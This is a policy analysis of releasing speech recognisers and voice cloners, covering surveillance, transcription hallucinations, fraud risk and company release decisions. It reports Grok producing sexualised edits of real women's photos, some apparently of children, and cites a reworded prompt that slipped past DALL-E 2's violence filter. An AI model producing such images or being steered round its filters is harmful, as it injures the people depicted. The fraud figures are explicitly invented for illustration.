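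Inaccurate transcription can also limit surveillance, and OpenAI's sentence about cost does not address accuracy. Unit 8200 turned to Microsoft because it lacked storage and computing power, which fits OpenAI's expectation, but it also had trouble with language. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an officer who led the unit's work on a large language model, said in a 2024 lecture that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, which is used in books and news, and not spoken dialects. +972 Magazine adds that spoken Arabic is scarce online, which makes such a model hard to train. Sayedoff was talking about models that process text, but speech recognisers also need examples of the speech they are meant to transcribe.

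Open weights are useful for surveillance because an agency can train the model further on its own intercepted calls, inside a closed network. Ori Goshen, who runs the Israeli company AI21 Labs, told +972 that a security agency cannot work with a service like ChatGPT and needs AI on a system with no connection to other networks. OpenAI refused the unit's request to integrate its language model into such a system, but it had already published Whisper, which the unit could have run offline without the company's permission.

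OpenAI's argument that releasing Whisper would make little difference is probably right for Unit 8200, because the unit had its own engineers, recordings and speech-to-text software. The argument is weaker for a local police force, a company that records its staff, or someone spying on a partner, because they may already have hundreds of hours of recordings but no means of building a recogniser. OpenAI did not distinguish between these users.

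### Identifying people by voice and face

A transcript may not identify the speaker, but for phone calls, the phone number often does. The Associated Press reports that intercepted calls in the Israeli system are attached to people's profiles, along with the time of the call and the names and numbers of those on the line. An agency with this information can trace a suspicious phrase to a particular person without speaker recognition.

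Speaker recognition becomes important when a phone number can't identify the speaker, for instance because someone borrowed a phone, bought a new SIM card or spoke near a hidden microphone. It can then pick out one person's voice across thousands of recordings, whatever that person talks about. People can try to evade a keyword search by avoiding certain words, but they can't easily change their voices. OpenAI's warning that Whisper might recognise specific individuals therefore describes a different hazard from transcription, and OpenAI's argument about the cost of transcription doesn't address that hazard.

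Face recognition can be used on people who are not speaking or using a phone. A camera can capture someone crossing a street, and many photographs on the internet have names attached. Technology companies have been more willing to withhold face recognition than transcription, although they have seldom abandoned it completely.

In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not sell general-purpose face recognition to other developers until it had worked through technical and policy questions. But Google Photos continued to group people's pictures by face, and in 2019 Google began offering approved media companies a tool that recognises celebrities. Google Photos, a consumer app, could do some of what the withheld product would have done. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers were using it, alongside software from the Israeli company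 Corsight, to identify people in Gaza.

In February 2025, Google removed from its public ethics policy a pledge not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance, the Associated Press reported.

Meta at first went further than Google. In November 2021 it shut down the system that recognised people in photographs and videos on Facebook, and said it would delete the stored face data of more than a billion people. Earlier that year a court had approved a $650 million settlement of claims that the company had broken Illinois's biometric privacy law. Meta said face recognition could still be useful for narrow purposes, such as helping people get back into locked accounts.

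Meta began testing two facial recognition checks in October 2024. One compares the face in a suspected scam advertisement with the profile pictures of the celebrity it seems to show, and the other compares a user's video selfie with the pictures on the account they want to recover. Both check a face against one known person. Meta extended them to Britain and the European Union in 2025. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its smart glasses that would tell wearers who they were looking at, which is much closer to the facial recognition it had shut down.

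Checking a selfie against one account is very different from identifying a stranger, even though the same model may do both. A company that promises "no face recognition" gives up selfie checks to prevent the identification of strangers, and may drop the whole promise once it wants selfie checks back. Companies' decisions to give up face recognition also had a limited effect on what others could do. Clearview AI, an American company, kept selling police forces a face search engine built on billions of photographs from the web.

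### Invented words and uneven accuracy

Transcription can also harm people when it gets their words wrong. Older recognisers tended to produce obvious nonsense when they failed. Whisper works more like a language model, predicting the text most likely to match the audio. During pauses or noise, it sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper model adds text that nobody said. In 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 short clips through OpenAI's hosted version of the model. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the recording. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or made false claims about people. Clips with longer silences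 produced more inventions, which put people with aphasia at a disadvantage because they often pause to find a word.

OpenAI has changed its models since, so that figure is out of date, but the fault persisted in later versions. In *Calm-Whisper* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3, released in late 2023, on recordings of city noise without speech. They traced more than three quarters of the invented text to three of the 20 attention heads they tested, which are parts of the model that determine which earlier information it uses. Retraining those three heads cut the inventions by over 80% with almost no loss of accuracy on real speech. This repair takes little retraining, but people who downloaded the original model still have the fault unless they replace their copy.

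A 1% error rate would be a nuisance in meeting notes but a serious problem in mass surveillance. Software that transcribed a million calls an hour and invented something in 1% of them would produce 10,000 false passages an hour. The true rate for phone calls could be higher, because calls last longer than the clips Koenecke's team used, or lower, because newer recognisers may invent less. But an analyst who searches the transcripts for threats will see only the calls in which threatening words appear, and these would include calls in which the software invented the violence.

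Translation adds further errors. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube also means "payment". The software once chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation missed it at first. The officer, who happened to be there, caught the mistake. Otherwise, people who had talked about payments could have ended up on target lists. The military says an Arabic-speaking officer has to review every translated call it uses to identify a target. This is a safeguard if reviewers listen to the original call, but that takes an extra step, and the intelligence officer worried that young colleagues under pressure to find targets quickly would jump to conclusions.

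Errors also fall unevenly on different speakers. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022), which introduced Whisper, reports that 117,000 hours of the training audio covered 96 languages other than English, an average of about 1,200 hours each, compared with well over 400,000 hours of English. OpenAI trained its later large models on over five million hours, according to the model card for *Whisper* large-v3-turbo, but that total does not show how accurately they transcribe any one language.

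Accuracy also varies by accent and dialect within a language. A 2020 study led by Koenecke, which predates Whisper, found that speech recognisers from five large companies got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. The gap is a reason to train on more varied speech, which would give more people usable captions and dictation but also make them easier to monitor. Poor accuracy doesn't protect them from surveillance, though, because an agency may act on an inaccurate transcript.

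Better accuracy would not necessarily reduce the harm. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the most pressing problem in the West Bank was the number of arrests the models made possible, more than their accuracy. A vague suspicion is often enough to hold someone there for six months without charge, and an officer with enough transcribed conversations can find grounds to suspect almost anyone.

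## Comparing the harm that recognition and synthesis can add

A fraudster who clones a voice harms one victim at a time, usually within minutes, and the victim normally finds out. An agency that transcribes phone calls can harm thousands of people who never learn they were recorded. A developer deciding whether to publish either kind of model needs to compare how much harm each release would add.

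Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of the harm already happens, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence that an open model makes things worse, asks how easily new defences could follow, and states the assumptions. By this standard, Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 study of voice cloning identified the threat clearly but barely compared open models with closed ones or with other tools a fraudster could use.

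### How much a cloning model adds to fraud

Suppose that without a new cloning model, fraudsters would make A attempts at impersonation in a year, and a share s₀ of them would succeed. Once the model is out, the share rises to s₁, and fraudsters make ΔA further attempts because the tool is cheap and easy. If each success costs the victim L on average, the release adds this much harm:

A(s₁ − s₀)L + ΔA·s₁·L

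The first term covers calls that fraudsters would have made anyway but that now succeed because the voice is convincing. The second covers calls that nobody would have made without the model.

No agency collects the real figures, so the numbers here are invented. If fraudsters make 100,000 attempts and a voice model raises their success rate from 0.5% to 0.8%, 300 more attempts succeed, which at $5,000 each cost victims $1.5 million. If the model also attracts 50,000 new attempts, 400 of those succeed and cost another $2 million. The release therefore adds $3.5 million to the $2.5 million that fraudsters would have taken anyway. In this example, the new attempts add more losses than the higher success rate does, so a model can be harmful just because it is easy to use and draws more people into trying fraud.

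The added harm is smaller if similar tools are already free, because most of the extra attempts have already happened and the success rate has risen.

| | No cloning tool available before | Similar tools already free |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made anyway (A) | 100,000 | 148,000 |
| Extra attempts (ΔA) | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| Success rate without the release (s₀) | 0.5% | 0.78% |
| Success rate with the release (s₁) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
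| Loss per success (L) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Harm added | $3.5 million | $228,000 |

For an ordinary cloning model in 2026, the right-hand column is closer to reality. Anyone can download the model described in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which clones voices in several languages. *MimicLM* (2026) reports that its system needs only three seconds of speech. But existing tools may work less well in some languages, where a new model could add more harm. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish cloning service whose developers did not release the weights.

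The formula makes some important simplifications. A fraudster who takes up cloning may make fewer calls of other kinds, in which case ΔA overstates the damage. Novices may succeed less often than experienced fraudsters, and people may grow warier as cloned-voice calls become common. An average loss also doesn't show the rare frauds against companies that cost millions.

### Choosing what to compare a release with

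The right-hand column counts other developers' releases as part of the background, and AI risk researchers disagree about whether a developer may do that. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of developers' policies found that they are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

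The choice matters because small increases in harm add up. Suppose ten developers publish cloning models one after another, and each model raises the success rate by 0.03 percentage points and attracts 5,000 more attempts. Each release adds roughly $280,000 to $420,000 in harm. If every developer accepts any added harm under $500,000, all ten publish, and together they add the same $3.5 million as the single release in the table.

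*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets the company relax its protections if a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. Companies wrote these policies for catastrophic risks, but the same reasoning applies to voices. Williams and colleagues object that a company can rarely verify a rival's protections, and that some harms grow with the number of users. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

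Companies have a reason to resist a fixed baseline. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a fixed historical standard as clear and consistent but warns that it could handicap developers, depending on what others do.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, rejects the idea of marginal risk. The post argues that if a laboratory's poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second careless laboratory does not excuse it. A commenter replied that when several developers are each likely to cause the same disaster, one more adds little risk, because the disaster will probably happen anyway. The post's author accepted that the original calculation had been too simple. Both points apply to voice cloning, where a tenth free model gives fraudsters very little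 that they don't already have, but all ten developers still share responsibility for the fraud.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, think researchers should set aside the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule is demanding for a developer whose rivals have already published, but sensible for one about to go first.

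Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them, so a baseline built on earlier open releases can only rise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging an open release only against previous ones is a slippery slope. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for open weights than for hosted models, with earlier warning thresholds.

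A developer needs both baselines. Comparing the model with current tools shows whether withholding it would protect anybody, while comparing with an earlier year shows how much harm the field has added, which is more useful to a regulator. Both comparisons should measure added harm as an absolute amount, not a percentage. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Defences can also reduce the added harm, and according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. For example, a bank that delays suspicious transfers lowers s₁ in the formula.

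### Why transcription needs a different measure

The fraud formula doesn't work for transcription, because searching phone calls doesn't involve attempts that succeed or fail, or a typical loss per success. Transcription changes how much speech an agency can search for the same money.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency has $1 million to spend. If human listeners cost $60 per hour of audio, the agency can cover about 16,700 hours. With software that costs $0.10 per hour, it can cover 10 million hours, 600 times as many. In a town where 200,000 people each spend 50 hours a year on the phone, the listeners could monitor about 330 people, while the software could monitor everyone.

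As with fraud, a release adds only what the agency couldn't already do. OpenAI charges 36 cents an hour for hosted Whisper, so the same budget would cover about 2.8 million hours, or 28% of the town's calls. With a free model that costs 10 cents an hour to run, the budget would cover all of them. An agency that already had a good recogniser would gain nothing.

Estimating harm from coverage takes further assumptions, such as how often officials act on what they find and how often they are wrong. People may also speak less freely if they think someone could search their calls. That harm can affect everyone in the town, including people no official ever looks up. Comparing it with $3.5 million in fraud losses requires putting a value on a private conversation.

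### Comparing the two harms factor by factor

Since the two harms have no common unit, a developer has to compare them one factor at a time.

| Factor | Transcription | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can misuse it | Anyone who can record or intercept other people's talk, from a jealous partner to a state | Anyone with a short recording of the person they want to imitate |
| Skill and money needed | Little for a few recordings, a great deal to intercept a whole population's calls | Little for a call to a family, more for a company fraud that needs research |
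| Whether the victim notices | Rarely | Usually, though often after paying |
| Whether the harm can be undone | An agency can delete transcripts but cannot give back months in detention | A bank can sometimes recover money, but a deceived voter cannot vote again |
| Defences | Encryption, and limits on interception and storage | Ringing back, second signatures and delayed payments |
| What legitimate users lose if developers withhold it | Subtitles, dictation, and transcription that keeps recordings private | Restored voices and dubbing in a speaker's own voice |
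| Whether an equivalent is public | Yes, including Whisper | Yes, though quality may vary by language |

More people seem able to misuse voice cloning than transcription, because a fraudster needs no special access to the victim. But the harm from transcription seems harder to notice. People report only the harms they know about, so a developer who counts reported incidents will underestimate that harm.

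*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), the main catalogue of harms from synthesis, relies on such reports. It examines 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 and sorts the harms by how a person encounters the system. Some people are the subject of a synthetic voice, such as a politician whose voice is used to say things they never said. Others interact with one, such as a grandparent who believes a grandchild's cloned voice is real. A third group suffers because of a synthetic voice they may never hear, and a fourth is excluded because the technology doesn't work for them, though Hutiri and colleagues found no reported incident of exclusion.

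One incident can combine several of these harms. In "swatting", anonymous callers use computer-generated voices to report bomb threats or other emergencies, so that police close a school or burst into someone's home. The caller deceives a police officer, and the people in the house suffer without hearing the voice. Callers can do this with a preset voice, so withholding voice cloning would not prevent it.

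Other harms happen before a developer decides how to release the model. Hutiri and colleagues describe voice actors who discovered that companies were using or selling synthetic copies of their voices. Some had signed contracts permitting this, one as early as 2005, long before anyone could have understood what that permission would mean. These actors lose work whether the company publishes the weights or sells access to a hosted service.

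A similar catalogue for transcription would probably be shorter, because people can't report that someone searched their calls if they don't know the calls were kept. The public learned of Unit 8200's archive through leaks and insiders.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Publishing a dangerous capability can also help people defend against it, as often happens with software flaws. Once a researcher reveals a flaw, the maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. AI researchers borrowed this argument in 2019 when they debated whether OpenAI should release its text generator GPT-2.

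Shevlane and Dafoe think the argument is weaker for AI, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the phone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. No software update can remove this habit, and most people would want to keep it because it is usually useful. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

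A bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity with a single decision, but millions of families each have to learn to hang up and ring back. OpenAI urged banks to make this change without releasing Voice Engine, so the need to warn people is a weak reason to release a voice cloner.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the work but could not have produced it themselves. For voice cloning, these people are mainly small-time fraudsters, while for transcription they are more likely to be local police forces or employers.

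Researchers can use a published voice synthesiser to build detectors, although attackers can also train their models to evade them. A published speech recogniser helps defenders even less, because better transcription does not strengthen the encryption and legal limits on interception that protect people from surveillance. The release of Whisper therefore looks no better than the release of a voice cloner if we consider only whether it helps attackers or defenders. The case for releasing Whisper has to rest on its ordinary uses, which Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out of their framework.

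### What legitimate users lose

Synthesis has ordinary uses as valuable as those of transcription. People who cannot speak can type and have a device read their words aloud. Someone with motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away speech, can record their voice while they still have it and later use a synthetic copy. A doctor can use spoken translation to talk to a patient whose language they don't know, and a dubbed lecture can keep the lecturer's own voice.

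*MimicLM* lists audiobooks and voice assistants among the uses of its system. *AudioCALM* (2026), which covers music and sound effects as well as speech, adds sound design for independent artists. It also mentions using synthetic audio to train speech recognisers, so restrictions on synthesis could slow improvements in transcription.

Most of these uses do not require cloning. A preset voice can read a book aloud, speak a translation or help someone order a coffee. Cloning is needed when people value hearing a particular person's voice, such as a familiar presenter's or one that a patient has lost. Withholding cloning therefore affects fewer people than withholding all synthesis, but no preset voice can replace what some of them would lose.

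There is little evidence on the size of these benefits. *BanglaBox* (2026), which describes a system that speaks and clones voices in Bangla, says the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of misuse when people use the system responsibly. But that condition excludes irresponsible users, who are the reason for concern.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps do not weigh benefits against risks. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) propose doing so by multiplying two ratios. The first is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The second is how much a restriction reduces misuse divided by how much it reduces legitimate use. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

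Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of voice cloning does one-fifth as much harm as legitimate use does good. Withholding cloning from everyone stops both, so the product of the two ratios is 0.2, and the restriction prevents five times as much good as harm. Now suppose a consent check that users cannot remove stops 80% of misuse and only 5% of legitimate use. Its second ratio is 16 (80% divided by 5%), so the product is 3.2, and the check would prevent more than three times as much harm as good.

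Transcription offers few checks of this kind. A secretly recorded conversation can sound just like a meeting that everyone agreed to record, so software can't reliably tell them apart. Any restriction affects both about equally, and is worthwhile only if the harm from misuse outweighs the benefits of subtitles, dictation and medical notes. This difficulty in targeting misuse is a better reason to treat transcription and cloning differently than the claim that transcription is harmless.

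Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that limit harm after someone has misused a system, or punish the person responsible, because a bank or a court knows more about the situation than the model's developer. They favour restricting capabilities when later measures fail, the harm is large, or the restriction barely affects legitimate users. Calling back and delaying payments work against cloned-voice fraud, which weakens the case for restricting the model itself. Surveillance by a repressive government is harder to address because the government may also control the police and the courts. Anderljung and Hazell cite the Chinese government's use of face and voice recognition in its persecution of the Uyghurs, and a proposal that democracies coordinate export controls on such technology. These controls can restrict a product but do little to limit access to weights that anyone can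 download.

### The same comparison for images

Image models also divide into those that analyse images, which can describe a photograph to a blind person or recognise a face, and those that generate them, which can draw an imaginary city or alter a photograph of a real person.

Sexual images made without the subject's consent show how much a new tool can add to an existing harm. People made them with Photoshop long before AI, but this took time and skill. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models posed considerable added risk because users can fine-tune them on pictures of a specific person and share the fine-tuned models with people who have no expertise. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so it is generally not feasible to stop them from circulating.

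The best-known recent case involved a hosted model, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. In January 2026 X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying users, and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

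The fraud formula fits this case only if L stands for an injury instead of a sum of money. A fake image can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so the success rate matters little and almost all the added harm comes from extra attempts.

That weakens the argument that a release adds little when similar tools exist. "Undressing" software was already years old, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. A developer using a post-AI baseline could have predicted that Grok's editing feature would make little difference. But Grok was free, required no separate app and gave its users an audience. A cloning tool built into a popular messaging app could increase fraud in the same way, even if its voices were no better than those already available.

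The company had not set adequate limits before people began using the feature, so keeping the model on its own computers did not prevent the abuse, but it did let the company add those limits afterwards.

Limits work better when they target the harmful function rather than words. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They also point out that a user could get around a ban on violent pictures by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. A rule against undressing people in uploaded photographs is narrower and doesn't affect someone who wants a picture of an imaginary city. Drawing an imaginary person is closer to using a preset voice, while altering a photograph of a real person is closer to cloning a voice.

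Image understanding resembles speech recognition in the same way. A model that describes photographs for blind users can also turn months of security footage into text, which an official can search for a man with a red rucksack without him noticing. The harm again depends on how much footage the official can afford to process. Face recognition corresponds to speaker recognition because it adds the man's name. X was able to restrict Grok's editing of photographs without switching off its ability to describe them.

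## Releasing the recogniser and withholding the synthesiser

Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each built a model that could clone a voice from a short recording, and none of them offered the weights for download. In 2025, Microsoft published a different voice-cloning model, withdrew its code within two weeks, and later published a speech recogniser from the same family.

### Three companies that kept their cloners back

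OpenAI published Whisper, its speech recogniser, in September 2022 and first developed Voice Engine, its voice synthesiser, within months of that. It wanted others to build applications with Whisper and use it for further research, but it released no part of Voice Engine for download.

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, a few partners were already testing it. Dimagi, for example, used it to give community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya. Partners had to obtain each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voices were artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices.

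OpenAI also thought any broad release should check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should use a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. Anyone with the weights could leave out both safeguards, so on these terms OpenAI could release Voice Engine as a hosted product but never as an open one. In March 2025, Best of AI's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* (2025) still described a limited preview, though OpenAI has since begun offering cloning to eligible customers.

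Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023. *Voicebox*, by Le, Vyas and colleagues, describes a model that fills in missing speech from a text and the surrounding sound. The model could copy a voice from a two-second sample, according to TechRadar's *Meta says its new speech-generating AI tool is too dangerous to release*. Meta published the paper, some samples and a description of a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. It withheld the model and the code "because of the potential risks of misuse", according to a statement that The Independent quoted. Meta also said it was important to be open with other researchers, eeNews Europe reported. It had recently published another multilingual synthesiser, so it did not object to releasing synthesisers in general.

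Microsoft had faced the decision first, with VALL-E in January 2023. Its researchers trained the model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, and it could imitate a speaker outside its training data from a three-second recording. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), six listeners rated how closely the clones resembled the real speakers on a scale from 1 to 5. VALL-E averaged 4.38, compared with 4.5 for genuine recordings and 3.45 for YourTTS, an older voice-cloning model that anyone could already download. The researchers warned that people could use VALL-E to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker, and suggested building a detector. According to AI Business' *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*, Microsoft put samples online but released no code. It came closest to giving a reason in the paper's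 warning about misuse.

Microsoft's researchers described the successor in *VALL-E 2* (June 2024) and said it had reached human parity on two standard sets of recordings. Microsoft called it "purely a research project" and had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public.

### VibeVoice, a family split after release

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. The user supplies a sample of each voice. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Twenty-four people rated eight long conversations for realism, expressiveness and overall appeal. The larger version averaged 3.76, compared with 3.66 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.40 for ElevenLabs' newest model. Microsoft was therefore giving away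 a model that could compete with paid services, at least for podcasts and similar recordings.

The researchers warned that people could use the model for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and asked users to keep it to research. Eleven days after the release, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, still has the announcement in its log, without any example of the misuse. An earlier version described the page as disabled "until we are confident", which sounded temporary, but the current one mentions only the removal.

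A volunteer had already posted a copy of the code on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's explanation appeared. That copy later gained support for fine-tuning the model to a new voice, so development of the cloner continued without Microsoft. Other users re-uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, and some copied those uploads. Microsoft has disabled the online demonstration but still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so anyone can combine them with a volunteer's copy of the code to get a working cloner.

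Microsoft's withdrawal mainly affected people who would have tried the model only if it took one click. This may have some value, because many of the extra fraud attempts a new tool attracts probably come from people who won't go to much trouble. But those people could also use other voice cloners. On a common test of short English clips, the smaller VibeVoice model scored 0.689 for similarity to the speaker, as measured by software, while an earlier cloner, MaskGCT, scored 0.714. VibeVoice was better at long conversations, but a fraudster doesn't need that to impersonate someone in a phone call to their mother.

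On 3 December 2025 Microsoft published a smaller synthesiser, VibeVoice-Realtime, which begins speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. This time Microsoft supplied the voices already converted into the numbers the model uses, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users who wanted another voice had to contact the company. Later that month Microsoft added 11 more English voices and voices in nine more languages.

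The recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR, followed on 21 January 2026, with weights, instructions for fine-tuning and an online demonstration. It transcribes up to an hour of audio in one pass and labels who spoke when. The labels don't name the speakers, but someone who knows which voice belongs to which person can extract everything that person said. Users can also give the model a list of names or technical terms it should recognise, so a clinic might enter drug names and a police force might enter suspects' names.

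Microsoft's risk notes on the project page cover deepfakes and disinformation but not surveillance. The company also promotes the recogniser on its commercial platform, where *VibeVoice ASR* gives a figure of 469,910 users. Microsoft has treated the cloner as hazardous and the recogniser as an ordinary product, even though the recogniser's speaker labels make it more useful for surveillance than plain transcription would be.

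### Developers that publish both

Alibaba's Qwen team published a recogniser and a voice cloner in the same month that Microsoft published only a recogniser. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) lists both Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The recogniser covers 30 languages and 22 Chinese dialects, and the cloner speaks ten languages. The smaller version of the cloner is 2.5 gigabytes, and volunteers have made a version of about 1.9 gigabytes that can run without a graphics card. Bartlett, who writes for people running models at home, recommends the cloner for an ordinary use, a private voice assistant.

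Another developer, Fish Audio, also publishes voice-cloning models but attaches more conditions. According to *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), it released the weights, fine-tuning code and software for running its S2 model. Fish Audio says the S2-Pro version can reproduce a voice from 10 to 30 seconds of audio and is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The licence, as recorded by ScanCode LicenseDB, permits research and non-commercial use, but businesses must request a separate one.

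Its newer model, Drama 3, appeared on 13 October 2026 under a different licence. Bartlett reports that companies with total revenue below $500,000 a year can use it commercially for free, but that anyone who wants to run it as a hosted voice service needs a separate licence. The model can also change one word in an existing recording, such as "Wednesday" to "Thursday", while keeping the rest natural. An audiobook producer could use this to fix a mistake, but someone could also use it to alter what a real person said.

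Fish Audio promises to act against violations of its licence and disclaims responsibility for illegal use. A licence like this can stop a competitor from selling the model, because a competitor can be identified and sued. But it does little to stop fraudsters, who are already breaking a more serious law and have no reason to operate openly.

### How many months withholding buys

The value of withholding a synthesiser depends partly on how soon people can download a comparable one. If any free voice cloner counts as comparable, the three companies gained no time, since YourTTS was free before any of their announcements. But VALL-E was much better. Software that compared the clones with real speakers scored VALL-E at 0.580 and YourTTS at 0.337, while two real recordings of the same person scored 0.754. A fraudster who had to use YourTTS in early 2023 was therefore at a real disadvantage.

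October 2024, when the open voice cloner F5-TTS was described, is a reasonable early date for a good replacement. August 2025 is a more cautious date, because listeners then preferred VibeVoice to some paid services. The table shows the number of months from each announcement to those two dates.

| Withheld model | Announced | Months until F5-TTS | Months until VibeVoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | 21 | 31 |
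| Voicebox | June 2023 | 16 | 26 |
| Voice Engine | March 2024 | 7 | 17 |
| VALL-E 2 | June 2024 | 4 | 14 |

These figures are rough because no single test compares all six models, and any good open cloner released before F5-TTS would shorten every gap. The numbers fall from top to bottom because the end dates stay the same, so the decline is not evidence that imitators became faster.

The months of delay also can't be added together. If Meta had published Voicebox in June 2023, OpenAI's refusal the following March would have protected very few people. Each company's restraint was more effective because the other two also held back. Together they may have kept a very good free cloner out of circulation for about two years, counting from VALL-E. Withdrawing VibeVoice achieved almost nothing, since copies were available immediately. Even without those copies, people would have had Qwen's cloner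 less than five months later.

Paid services shorten the delay further. Start-ups were already selling voice cloning in March 2024, so OpenAI's decision only delayed when a fraudster could run a comparable model privately.

The invented fraud figures used earlier can help estimate how much fraud a seven-month delay might prevent. If no similar tool were available, a new cloner would add $3.5 million of fraud a year, so the delay would prevent about $2 million. If similar tools were already free, the cloner would add $228,000 a year, and the delay would prevent about $133,000. Voice Engine in March 2024 probably falls between these cases, because cloning was easy to buy but good free models were scarcer. One has to weigh either amount against seven months in which patients and people who dub videos had fewer ways to use the technology.

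Research papers help explain why the delays were not longer. Voicebox used flow matching, which turns random noise into speech in small steps, and F5-TTS uses it too. Meta withheld Voicebox's weights but published the method, so a competent team could concentrate on data and computing power. A company that wanted a longer delay would have had to withhold the paper as well, which would have hindered researchers who build detectors or study speech.

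Speech recognition also helps developers build voice cloners, which complicates a policy of releasing recognisers and withholding synthesisers. A synthesiser learns from recordings paired with text, and only a small part of the world's recorded speech has a transcript. VALL-E's researchers trained a recogniser on 960 hours of transcribed audio and used it to label the 60,000 hours that the cloner learned from. Peng and colleagues used Whisper to check whether VibeVoice had spoken the right words. Whisper wasn't essential to either project, since other recognisers exist. But every good free recogniser makes it a little cheaper to build the next cloner, so publishing recognisers probably shortens the delay that withholding cloners can achieve.

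### What companies and governments can do with the time

A delay helps only if people use it to prepare. OpenAI urged banks to drop voice checks, and it also wanted the public to learn about deceptive audio and governments to consider rules protecting people's voices. OpenAI said it had begun showing a prototype to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, more than six months before the public announcement. Policymakers probably learn more from hearing a copy of a voice they know than from reading a warning.

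But OpenAI could have demonstrated the model to policymakers and still released it a few weeks later. The company also wanted to learn from limited use. Jeff Harris, a member of its product staff, told TechCrunch that it wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have protections ready. A commentator for GZERO Media replied that nobody needed a limited trial to discover the risks, since criminals were already imitating children to get money from their parents.

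The commentator is right that the main risks were obvious by March 2024, and a trial with a few carefully chosen companies was never likely to reveal how fraudsters would behave. A trial can still show whether a safeguard works, for instance how often a consent check wrongly rejects a hoarse patient. That helps with running a hosted service but is of little use for deciding whether to publish weights.

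The three companies were also vague about how long they would withhold their models. Meta and OpenAI both withheld theirs "at this time", and Microsoft "currently" had no plans to release VALL-E 2. OpenAI came closest to setting conditions, with its consent check and its list of blocked voices, but it set no deadline for the banks and no measure of public awareness. If a company withholds a model so that others can prepare, it should say what they need to do and check periodically whether they have done it. Otherwise a competitor can end the delay by publishing something similar while the banks are no better prepared than before.

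### Caution, publicity and commerce

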